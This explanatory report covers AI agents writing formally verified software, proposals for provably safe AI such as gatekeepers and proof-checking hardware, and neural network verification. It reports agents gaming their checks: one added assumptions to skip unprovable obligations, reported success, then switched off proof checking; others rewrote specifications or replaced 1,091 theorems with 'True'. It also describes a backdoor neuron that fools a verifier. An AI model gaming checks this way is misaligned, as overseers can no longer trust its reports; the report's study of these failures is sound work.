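- *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a compiler that translates programs while they run, with a proof that reaches the machine code. It took four weeks.
- Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports five weeks for a project that ran from application code through a verified compiler to a processor design sent for manufacture.

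### The Philipp study

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes what went wrong when AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs. Under Philipp's supervision, they wrote cryptographic routines, software for secure connections and a messaging client in SPARK and Ada. The collection has 77,700 lines, including one small component that a person wrote, and SPARK's prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations.

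The collection is about nine times the size of seL4, but most of the proofs show only that the code has no run-time errors, which is a weaker property than functional correctness. Only some parts, such as the hash functions, AES encryption and one method of agreeing on keys, have proofs of functional correctness. Philipp did not prove that any of the communication protocols work as intended or are secure.

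Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. The estimate rests on one component, FrodoKEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a similar version and prove the absence of run-time errors. Philipp supervised the agents for about six hours, which gives the factor of 40. Including his review and the time he spent preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20. He calls the comparison only illustrative. A more experienced developer might have been faster, and the proof did not cover functional correctness.

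The agents' FrodoKEM also had a defect that the proofs did not catch. FrodoKEM comes in several sizes, and the routine that encodes a message should pack a different number of bits into each value depending on the size. The agent's code always packed two, which is correct only for the smallest size. This caused no overflow or out-of-bounds access, so the prover reported no error. The code also passed the official tests for the smallest size, and only the tests for the larger sizes revealed the error.

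Another defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard requires both sides to compute their encryption keys by hashing K, H, X and the session identifier in that order, where K is a shared secret, H is a hash of the earlier messages and X indicates which key to make. The agent swapped H and X. Every proof obligation succeeded, and so did the opening exchange, which does not use these keys. When the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation, the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program could still have communicated with each other, because both would have computed the same incorrect keys.

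In both cases, nobody had specified the property that the code violated. The agent also skipped proofs of properties that were in the specification. While working on ML-KEM, it could not prove some obligations, so it added statements that made the prover assume them, and then reported success. Philipp noticed this in review and banned the practice. Later, the agent switched off proof checking for many pieces of code instead. He could not ban that completely because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof. He therefore relies on written instructions and human review.

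### Which costs have fallen

The human labour needed to write proofs has fallen most. In the comparisons for xv6 and FrodoKEM, it appears to have fallen by a factor of 20 or more. Both comparisons are rough, but the way the researchers counted hours is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

Maintaining a proof also takes much less work than it used to. Because the xv6 proof covers the compiled kernel, even a small edit can move addresses throughout it and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for new versions of the code 26 times. In the 25 cases they could measure, the median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts. The slowest took 12.2 hours, after a change that also affected the specification. Agents can also extend a proved program. One agent spent 24 hours on the Lean version of CompCert, adding three optimisations and proving them correct.

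Building tools probably takes less work now too, since the 102 days for xv6 included building a new framework, while tools and libraries took up much of seL4's 25 person-years.

Agents can write specifications cheaply as well. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.62 per program, and contrasts this with a project in which people spent five months specifying and verifying a parser for security certificates. But agent-written specifications may be wrong. Only 56% of those in SWE-PROOF passed an audit.

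Working out what to prove is still slow. Spiwack (2026), in *Are we formal proofs yet?*, had an agent write and prove a small logic solver while he wrote the specifications. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and each time he forgot part of it, the agent spent a long while trying to prove something false before he could correct the mistake. He finished much faster than if he had written the proofs himself, but he thinks writing the program by hand without proofs would have been faster still. Kaashoek and Zeldovich likewise found that changing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. On three occasions, they needed three attempts to state a problem well enough for the agents to solve it.

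Agents have also added work, because someone has to check that they have not weakened the statements. Spiwack's agent altered his specifications and assumed lemmas that it should have proved. When Wang and colleagues first audited their translation of CompCert, they found that agents had replaced 1,091 theorem statements with "True", which is trivial to prove. Checking and repairing the definitions and statements used 59% of the project's tokens, compared with 27% for the proofs.

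In the xv6 project, a theorem about crash recovery assumed that the computer restarted with a fresh disk, so it did not cover files saved before the crash. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document. The researchers had not read the whole document and learned of the problem only when they asked whether the work was complete.

The proof kernel checks the 1.6 million lines of the xv6 development, so nobody has to read them all. But to know what the theorem about the screen means, a person has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions, as well as the processor model. The definitions alone are more than two thirds as long as xv6 itself.

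## What proposals for provably safe AI ask to be proved

Some researchers want companies to deploy powerful AI systems only with a proof of safety. The main proposals date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could not yet write long proofs about software, and they depended on AI gaining that ability. They differ mainly in whether the proof covers the code and chips that make up the AI, the AI's effects on the outside world, or ordinary software around it.

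### Hardware that refuses unproved code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro assume that some future AI systems will be hostile and much more intelligent than people. They argue that even such a system cannot prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They therefore want dangerous machines to act only after checking a proof that the action is safe.

Proposals for provably safe AI rely mainly on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code.

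They would combine this with *provably compliant hardware*, chips that run only code with a valid proof. Running unproved code on such a chip would then be physically impossible. Other devices would have similar checks. Someone who wanted to release an engineered virus might need design software, chips to run it, a DNA synthesiser and drones, and each would require a proof of safety.

These proofs are mostly about conventional code. Tegmark and Omohundro think large neural networks are too messy to verify easily. They would use the networks to discover algorithms, have AI turn those algorithms into ordinary programs with proofs, and deploy only those programs. People would remain responsible for the specifications, with help from AI.

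Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control. A computer has a finite number of states, so either some sequence of steps violates a given safety property or there is a proof that none does. If such a sequence exists, a capable enough AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a mathematical model of the computer, but an attack can also exploit something the model omits, as Spectre did with timing. Their paper lists better formal models of hardware among the open problems.

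### A specification for a geofenced chip

Another of their challenge problems is a *geofenced* AI chip, which works only in permitted places. They suggest that it could limit the spread of AI and prevent some misuse. A first attempt at its specification might be:

At every time t, if the chip is computing, it is inside region R.

No chip design can guarantee this by itself, because a chip knows only what its receiver reports. The specification has to separate what the chip must do from what the proof assumes:

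- *Requirement.* The chip computes only if it has a position reading, at most 10 seconds old, that is inside R and at least m metres from the border.
- *Sensor assumption.* Every reading is within 20 metres of the true position.
- *Movement assumption.* The chip never travels faster than 250 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner.
- *Tampering assumption.* Nobody can alter the chip, its clock or its receiver without making it shut down.

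The chip can travel 2,500 metres in 10 seconds, so m must be at least 2,520. With that margin, the requirement and the assumptions together imply the original statement.

A proof about the chip's design can establish only the requirement, so an attacker would probably target the assumptions, for example by broadcasting false GPS signals. Tegmark and Omohundro also list trustworthy sensors and tamper detection as challenge problems, and suggest comparing several sensors with one another.

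The original statement may also be the wrong one to prove. It restricts where the chip is, but a chip in a permitted data centre can serve a user on the other side of the world. If the purpose is to keep AI away from certain people, the specification lacks a requirement about who can use the chip.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

A larger group, which includes Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general scheme. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system by three components:

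- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The sorting routine needed no world model because its specification covered only the input and the output, but a requirement that a robot injure nobody does need one, since the robot's output is just a set of signals to its motors. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, rather than an absolute guarantee.

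Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none<br>1: a trained black-box simulator | 2: a learned model, tested against models by people<br>3: a model of causes and probabilities that experts have fully audited | 4: a model with a proof that it correctly simplifies the laws of physics<br>5: none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
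| Safety specification | 0: none<br>1: the opinions of human judges<br>2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties<br>4: logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts<br>5: parts written by AI and audited by people | 6: hand-written rules for comprehensive properties<br>7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee<br>1–3: increasingly systematic tests | 4–5: automated searches for failures<br>6–7: searches that would cover every case if they ran forever | 8: a search with a known limit on what remains unchecked<br>9: a proved limit on the probability of failure<br>10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

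"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above on its scale. One system can mix levels, with a detailed physical model of its sensors and a much cruder model of people. For human behaviour, the paper suggests listing everything a person might do, without probabilities, and checking that the AI is safe in every case. This avoids having to predict what people will do, but if the list is long, the requirement to be safe in every case could rule out nearly every useful action.

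### The gatekeeper

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for a programme to try this approach. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, its original plan, called the arrangement a *gatekeeper*. AI would do three jobs in it:

- help experts write world models and specifications, which people would then audit;
- search for proofs and write them up as certificates, which a small proved program would check;
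- train a controller whose behaviour is easy to verify.

The certificate can cover a whole controller before deployment, or a checker can try to certify each action just before the AI takes it. If the checker cannot certify an action in time, a simple backup controller takes over. The second approach requires no proof about the neural network that proposes the actions.

Dalrymple named the balancing of electricity grids as a possible early demonstration. A much simplified example is an island with one generator and a battery that holds up to 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). Each hour, an AI sets the generator's output, g, between 0 and 80 megawatts (MW). Demand, d, is uncertain but stays between 40 and 60 MW. If the battery starts the hour with b MWh, it ends with:

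b + g − d

This formula and the range for demand are the world model. The safety specification requires the battery to stay between 0 and 100 MWh, because the island loses power if it runs out and has nowhere to put surplus power if it is full. The checker tests the highest and lowest demand, and accepts g only if both of these are true:

b + g − 60 ≥ 0

b + g − 40 ≤ 100

Suppose the AI expects demand to be 45 MW and proposes an output of 45 MW to save fuel. If the battery holds 30 MWh, it will end the hour with between 15 and 35 MWh, so the checker accepts. If it holds only 10 MWh, demand of 60 MW would leave it 5 MWh short, so the checker rejects the proposal.

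The backup controller then sets the output to 60 MW if the battery holds less than 50 MWh, and to 40 MW otherwise. The battery gains between 0 and 20 MWh at 60 MW, and loses between 0 and 20 MWh at 40 MW. The battery therefore stays within its limits, and by induction it always will, whatever the AI proposes.

This proof is about the checker, the backup controller and the model of the grid. It does not show that the AI saves any fuel. If the checker rejected all of the AI's proposals, the backup controller would still run the island's grid safely, but the AI would be useless.

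The proof also fails to protect the island if demand leaves its range. With 10 MWh in the battery and demand of 75 MW, even the backup leaves the island 5 MWh short. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system meets its specification for n steps with probability at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If the chance of demand leaving its range is one in a million each hour, the guarantee is 99.1% for one year and 91.6% for ten years. That probability has to come from data about demand, not from the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and limiting how long a system can run before it must pass verification again.

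Harm to people is harder to specify than an empty battery. Dalrymple gives an example of such a requirement, which in words is:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

An AI that does nothing meets this requirement, just as the empty list met the first sorting specification. Dalrymple's plan therefore includes separate specifications for success at the task.

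"Doing nothing" needs a careful definition too. If the AI is the only thing running the island's generator, doing nothing causes a blackout. The requirement would then not protect anyone whom that blackout would harm, so it would allow the AI to cause the same blackout deliberately. It would be better to compare the AI's actions with what the backup controller would do.

### ARIA's change of course

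Dalrymple's original plan also aimed to bring about international agreement. He wanted to show that AI inside gatekeepers could produce more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI, and could protect humanity from rogue AI in under 15 years. In a simplified game-theoretic model, governments and companies would then have reason to agree to use the most powerful AI only inside gatekeepers.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine learning work. It also funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

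In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities the award was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have found no applicant worth funding. General coding agents have since succeeded at writing proofs, which suggests he was right.

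ARIA then dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems such as power grids. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, this relied on the possibility that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but they since had. Nora Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser.

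The programme made the change explicit in its new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, in which Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs. She judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Cybersecurity became its first application because the need is urgent and AI is making attacks easier. Dalrymple had also noted that results come faster in information technology than in physical systems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a proved firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires.

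In the same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. The proofs are to cover attacks that work by "sending bits through wires", but not those that exploit deceived staff, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers, or physical side channels. ARIA cites an estimate that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, so even if the software stopped every attack the proofs cover, most of the cost would remain.

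Because proved software can still have flaws, ARIA also wants an independent red team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, teams build and prove a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight such projects with £22 million. Their targets include both software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

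The change of course also altered what the proofs are about. The original plan was to prove claims about an AI's effects on the world. The cybersecurity projects mostly use AI to write proofs about other software, which resembles the work on seL4 and CompCert. A formally verified firewall can stop an AI from opening a forbidden connection, but it does not restrict what the AI sends over a permitted one.

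### From firewalls to general AI

The proposals cover a wide range of proof targets, which the table orders roughly by how much of the outside world the specification has to describe.

| Target | What a proof would show | What it would assume |
|---|---|---|
| A firewall | Only permitted traffic gets through | The compiler and hardware work correctly |
| A program that AI translates from C to Rust | Both versions behave the same way | The formal models of both languages are right |
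| A geofenced chip | The chip stops unless its readings place it in the region | The readings are accurate and tampering causes a shutdown |
| A power grid controller | Supply and demand stay in balance | Demand and equipment behave as modelled |
| A self-driving car | The car obeys its rules in specified scenarios | The models cover the traffic and weather it meets |
| A general AI assistant | It harms nobody | The definition of harm is right, and the world model covers everything the AI can affect |

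A small change in a target's wording can move it far down this list. Dalrymple and colleagues say that making DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs no complex specification. If the specification is a fixed list of forbidden sequences, the machine only has to compare strings of letters. But they also propose screening that rejects any sequence someone could use to produce a pathogen. That requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease, and an error in that model could let a dangerous sequence through even if the software has a valid proof.

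Self-driving cars are harder to prove safe than trains because they meet a much wider range of situations and cannot always stop safely. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the car continuously check whether its surroundings still fit the world model and, if they don't, switch to a backup system with a shorter list of safety rules.

Ammann's plan also moves from software towards physical systems as the tools improve. She treats scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the economy, as a separate challenge. The causes they model are often uncertain, so she suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A proof could then show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but not that the model will predict the epidemic correctly.

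For a general AI, even one rule is hard to write down. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and on many facts about their circumstances, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. That could allow a simpler world model, but the verifier would need a reliable way to determine what a neural network believes.

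## Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can prove how a neural network's outputs depend on its inputs, but mostly for networks far smaller than those behind chatbots. No current tool can prove what a network represents as true.

Proofs about ordinary software build on the programmer's reasons, such as why each step of insertion sort keeps the list in order. A trained network has no such reasons behind it, because training adjusts its *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody chooses any single weight to do a particular job. There is usually no full specification either. Someone who could define exactly which images show a stop sign would have little need for a network to recognise one. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately uses "properties" instead of "specifications" for what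 the tools prove.

### Local robustness

The most common property is *local robustness*. Take an image p and a small number ε. The network is robust at p if:

for every image q whose pixel values all lie within ε of those of p, the network puts q in the same class as p.

This means that small changes, often invisible to people, can't change the network's answer, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. A network that labels every image a stop sign is robust everywhere, just as a routine that always returned the empty list met the first sorting specification. The property also doesn't cover a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker changes some pixels by much more than ε.

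A verifier cannot try every image in the range, so it works out bounds for each neuron. Most neurons in these networks compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. The tiny network below has two inputs (u and v), two layers of two neurons each, and a score s. A positive score means "stop sign". The first layer comes from an example in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026).

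- Layer 1: a = max(0, 2u − v) and b = max(0, v)
- Layer 2: c = max(0, a + b) and d = max(0, b)
- Score: s = c − d + 1

Suppose the original input is u = 1 and v = 2, and ε is 1. Then u lies between 0 and 2, and v between 1 and 3. The sum 2u − v ranges from −3, when u is 0 and v is 3, to 3, when u is 2 and v is 1. So a lies between 0 and 3. The verifier continues in this way, using only the bounds from the layer before.

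| | Computed bounds | True range |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| b | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| c | 1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| d | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| s | −1 to 6 | 1 to 4 |

The bounds for c are too loose because c can be 6 only if a and b are both 3, but a is 3 only when v is 1 and b is 3 only when v is 3. The calculation of s repeats the mistake by treating c and d as unrelated. After three steps, the computed range is more than twice as wide as the true one. The network is robust, since s is always at least 1, but a lower bound of −1 doesn't prove it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls such errors "stupid mistakes". They are safe because bounds that are too wide can make a proof fail but can't make a false property look true.

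Better verifiers track how the neurons depend on the inputs. Many use *zonotopes*, shapes that record which quantities vary together. According to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), a zonotope passes through a weighted sum without losing precision, so only replacing negative values loosens the bounds.

Verifiers can also split the problem into cases. If 2u − v is negative, a is 0 and s is b − b + 1, which is 1. Otherwise, s is a + 1, which is at least 1. The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust. But each neuron whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, and 300 such neurons could produce about 2 × 10^90. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method is fast in every case. Verifiers for large networks therefore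 usually leave some true properties unproved.

### From collision avoidance to image recognition

The classic test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs. In 2017, researchers published ten properties that the outputs should have when the inputs are within given ranges. Checking one property took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

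The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy part of an annual verification contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample showing it was false in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

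The contest has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track, and the 2026 contest had 13 verifiers and 24 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 problems with no wrong answers. Two researchers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

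| Network | Weights | Property | Time limit | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Conditions on the advice | 116 seconds | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness, ε = 1/255 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 proved, the rest undecided |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 100 seconds | 139 of 200 proved, 38 refuted |
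| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in some or all pixels | 20 minutes on average | All 18 proved |

The number of weights is a poor measure of how hard it is to prove something about a network, so the VGG16 result doesn't show that large networks in general are within reach. Some of the 18 VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves few neurons that could be either active or inactive. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 problems undecided. Those problems were hard partly because their designers had removed the easy ones, and partly because transformers use more complicated operations than the network above.

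Language models are transformers too, and far larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, 7,000 times as many as VGG16. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), one of the closest results, proves bounds for single attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. In the second layer, with ε = 0.001, the method settled 47.9% of 480 queries, compared with 0.2% for an older method. These bounds apply to the numbers inside the model, not to the text it writes. Local robustness is also harder to define for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

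Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but it then makes more mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Ladner and colleagues list a network that classifies 83.5% of the images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, its answer is both correct and proved robust at ε = 2/255. For a network trained for ε = 8/255, which is still only about 3% of the brightness range, the same two figures are 57.2% and 35.5%.

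### Proved networks that fail

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and inputs as exact real numbers, but computers round. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. In standard floating-point arithmetic, 10^20 + 2020 − 10^20 gives 0 because the 2020 is lost in rounding, while 10^20 − 10^20 + 2020 gives the correct answer, 2020.

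Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to robustness proofs from the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened an image until the verifier only just certified the network as robust around it. They then found the image within distance ε of the darkened one that came closest to changing the network's classification, and made tiny random changes to it, looking for one that rounding errors would make the network misclassify. They tried 32 images on each of two small networks, with five ways of carrying out the arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

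The false environment assumption here is that the machine computes exactly. An ordinary user is unlikely to run into such an image, since it has to lie almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. But people prove robustness mainly to stop attackers, who can search for one. Jia and Rinard had to darken their starting images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar failures for unaltered test images.

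Zombori and colleagues attacked the trusted base instead. They designed a network in which one neuron adds a huge number, subtracts it, and then adds 1. The network gets 1, but the solver that MIPVerify uses may add in a different order and get 0. MIPVerify then misses a class of outputs. It gave the wrong answer for every version of the basic design, with each of three solvers. The researchers also showed how to hide such a neuron in a network that reads handwritten digits, so that one slightly brighter pixel in the corner could trigger any behaviour they chose. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but the researchers expect that other attacks are possible.

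Jia and Rinard suggest making the network's numbers so coarse that rounding errors cannot affect them. Another remedy is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems in C for this, with networks of up to 170,000 weights.

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers lost points for wrong answers or for missing or invalid counterexamples. A last-minute bug in one, Agate, spoiled its counterexamples and caused 955 of the 1,135 penalties. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, in a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods.

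Such penalties probably understate the number of false proofs. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. That could be a real advance, but on another set of image problems, ACT produced only 35 proofs to the winner's 127. The designers of the transformer problems had tried to remove every case with a counterexample, so a verifier that approved everything could also have scored 200 without a penalty. A certificate that others could check would show whether ACT's proofs are valid. Ladner and colleagues want to require one eventually, as Philipp already does for the solver behind Verus.

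The contest has had trouble with specifications too. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits within a small tolerance, which in effect changed the property. One verifier could prove the original property while another refuted the altered one, and the judges could count both as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must meet the limits exactly. The old specification language also had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed slightly in what they accepted.

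### Certificates and monitors

It is often easier to prove something about a small component that keeps a network's actions safe. Suppose a network drives a car towards a wall. The car is d metres away, travels at v metres per second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/10 metres to stop. A *certificate* for this system is the condition:

d ≥ v²/10

The car never hits the wall if three things are true:

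- The condition holds at the start.
- Whenever the condition holds, the car has not gone through the wall. This is true because v²/10 is never negative.
- If the condition holds before an action by the network, it also holds afterwards.

The last of these still requires a proof about the network, but only for one action at a time. A *runtime monitor* needs no proof about the network. Like Dalrymple's gatekeeper, it checks each action in advance and has a safe fallback, here full braking. Under full braking, d and v²/10 shrink by the same amount, so the condition stays true however large the driving network is.

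Few systems have a certificate as simple as v²/10. Researchers therefore train a second network to serve as the certificate and use a solver to check it for every state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) calls this approach neural proofs. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, 2024) uses it for chip designs.

The 2026 contest shows the current scale of these proofs. One set of problems has 12 certificates for control tasks, each with two to six quantities to track and a network of 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The best verifiers settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. In another set, about a network that keeps a small drone stable, the two best verifiers settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs. But the drone in these proofs is a small neural network that researchers trained to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions, so the proofs may not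 apply to a real drone that moves differently.

Monitors for language models are harder to build, because no formula separates harmful text from harmless text. One set of problems in the contest uses two small networks, of about 4,000 weights each, which could screen messages before they reach a larger system. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate, unproved model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

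The best verifiers proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples for the other 662. Some of those counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in a box may not correspond to any real sentence. A user may also word the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

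## Whether the software record carries over to AI

Researchers can now verify small monitors on boxes of known sentences, which is a long way from proving that a general AI is safe. But suppose that developers did obtain such a proof. The software record supports an argument that it would help less than people might hope:

1. Proved code has very few defects of the kind its proof excludes.
2. The remaining defects gather in the specification, the trusted base and the environment assumptions.
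3. For AI, these three are larger and less well understood than for ordinary software.
4. A capable adversary, human or AI, will look for defects there.
5. A safety proof for a general AI would therefore leave most of the risk in place.

The conclusion does not follow by logic alone, because "most" is a claim about quantities. Someone could accept premises 1 to 4 and still think the proof would remove nine tenths of the risk.

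### Premises 1 and 2: defects in proved software

Both premises are partly true by definition, since a valid proof whose assumptions hold rules out the defects in question. The evidence still matters, because the proofs could have been invalid or the code around them full of defects. In the best projects, neither happened. Csmith never exposed a wrong translation in CompCert's proved passes, and the developers of HACL* found only two specification errors in nine years.

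These projects are not a random sample of software, though. Most were small, and a product a thousand times the size of seL4 has far more interface code and configuration files. The teams were also unusually skilled, but skill does not easily explain differences within a project, such as the one between HACL*'s proved and unproved code.

The tasks were also stable, so railway engineers could correct and reuse their specifications for years. Nobody has had that much practice at specifying what a general AI should do. A team that gives up on a proof has little to publish, so the record covers what happens after a proof succeeds but not how often attempts succeed.

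This suggests that a typical new project would have more defects outside its proof than seL4 or CompCert had. It casts little doubt on premise 1, because a machine-checked proof means the same thing whoever wrote it.

Another weakness of Premise 2 is that people look for bugs where they expect to find them. Someone who knows that a library has a proved core may spend all their time on its file parser. Two of the searches largely avoided this bias. Csmith's random programs went through both the proved and unproved parts of CompCert, and the AI agent that attacked lean-zip did not know that any of the code had a proof. According to kirancodes.me, the agent still rated the code among the most memory-safe it had analysed.

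People probably undercount specification errors, because these errors often don't cause a crash. KRACK, for example, went unnoticed for over a decade. Suppose a system has ten interface bugs and ten specification errors, and its users find nine of the bugs but only one of the errors. Published reports would then attribute 90% of the defects to interface code, although the true share is half. This bias matters for AI because the specification of a general AI would be especially hard to get right.

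### Premise 3: modelling the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but this guarantee did not cover the physical landing, or even a faulty transistor in the computer.

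Dickson adds that the most serious AI threats involve people, whom nobody can simulate in enough detail. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, about the limit of the field. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need data about the body's starting state, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only a millionth of one brain. Even self-driving cars come with no guarantee that they will not crash, though companies have strong reasons to want proofs for them.

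Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing library, reaches a similar conclusion in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification, but thinks that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Ammann answered both of them in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her main reply is that a world model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. Let R be the set of everything that could really happen after an action, and M the set of everything that the model allows. The model is a *sound overapproximation* if M contains all of R:

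R ⊆ M

If every outcome in M is safe, every outcome in R must be safe too. The model does not have to predict which outcome will occur or use complete data about the starting state. The model of the island's power grid, for example, gave only a range for demand.

This is a good answer to the point about simulating every cell, but it has two drawbacks. As M grows, the verifier rejects more useful actions. Mathematics also cannot establish that M contains all of R, because R is a fact about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for such conservative models only where feasible.

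In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that people could build models that are both sound and useful. He considered the approach vaporware until someone demonstrated it. He also thought that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real, but this seems wrong, since the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can detect when the model no longer fits. His request for a demonstration is fair. Another reader objected that the proposal was less than a year old, but ARIA has since dropped its planned second round of funding for physical systems, which makes its programme less likely to produce a demonstration.

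Hatfield-Dodds says that the weights of large neural networks are intractable to reason about, and Ammann, who defends provably safe AI, largely agrees. Omohundro, another defender, also doubts that existing methods would work for transformers. Both defenders rely on gatekeepers instead.

Dickson also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications. Later experience partly supports him. Agents now write long proofs cheaply, while the people directing them spend much of their time deciding what to prove. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that automatic translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. Ammann has come to a similar view, writing in her 2026 plan for ARIA that as proof scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding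 assumptions".

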